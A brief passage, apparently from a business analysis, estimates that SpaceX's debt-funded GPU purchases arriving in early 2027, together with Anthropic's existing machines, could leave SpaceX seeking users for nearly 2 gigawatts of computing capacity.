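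That possibility is more serious because the GPUs bought with the new debt would, according to Musk, arrive in the first two quarters of 2027. At SpaceX's second-quarter cost of about $39 per watt, $40 billion would pay for roughly a gigawatt. Anthropic's current machines draw perhaps another 0.9 gigawatts, if the capacity added since June consists of the newest chips. SpaceX could therefore have to find users for almost 2 gigawatts at about the same time, more than its total installed capacity at the end of September.
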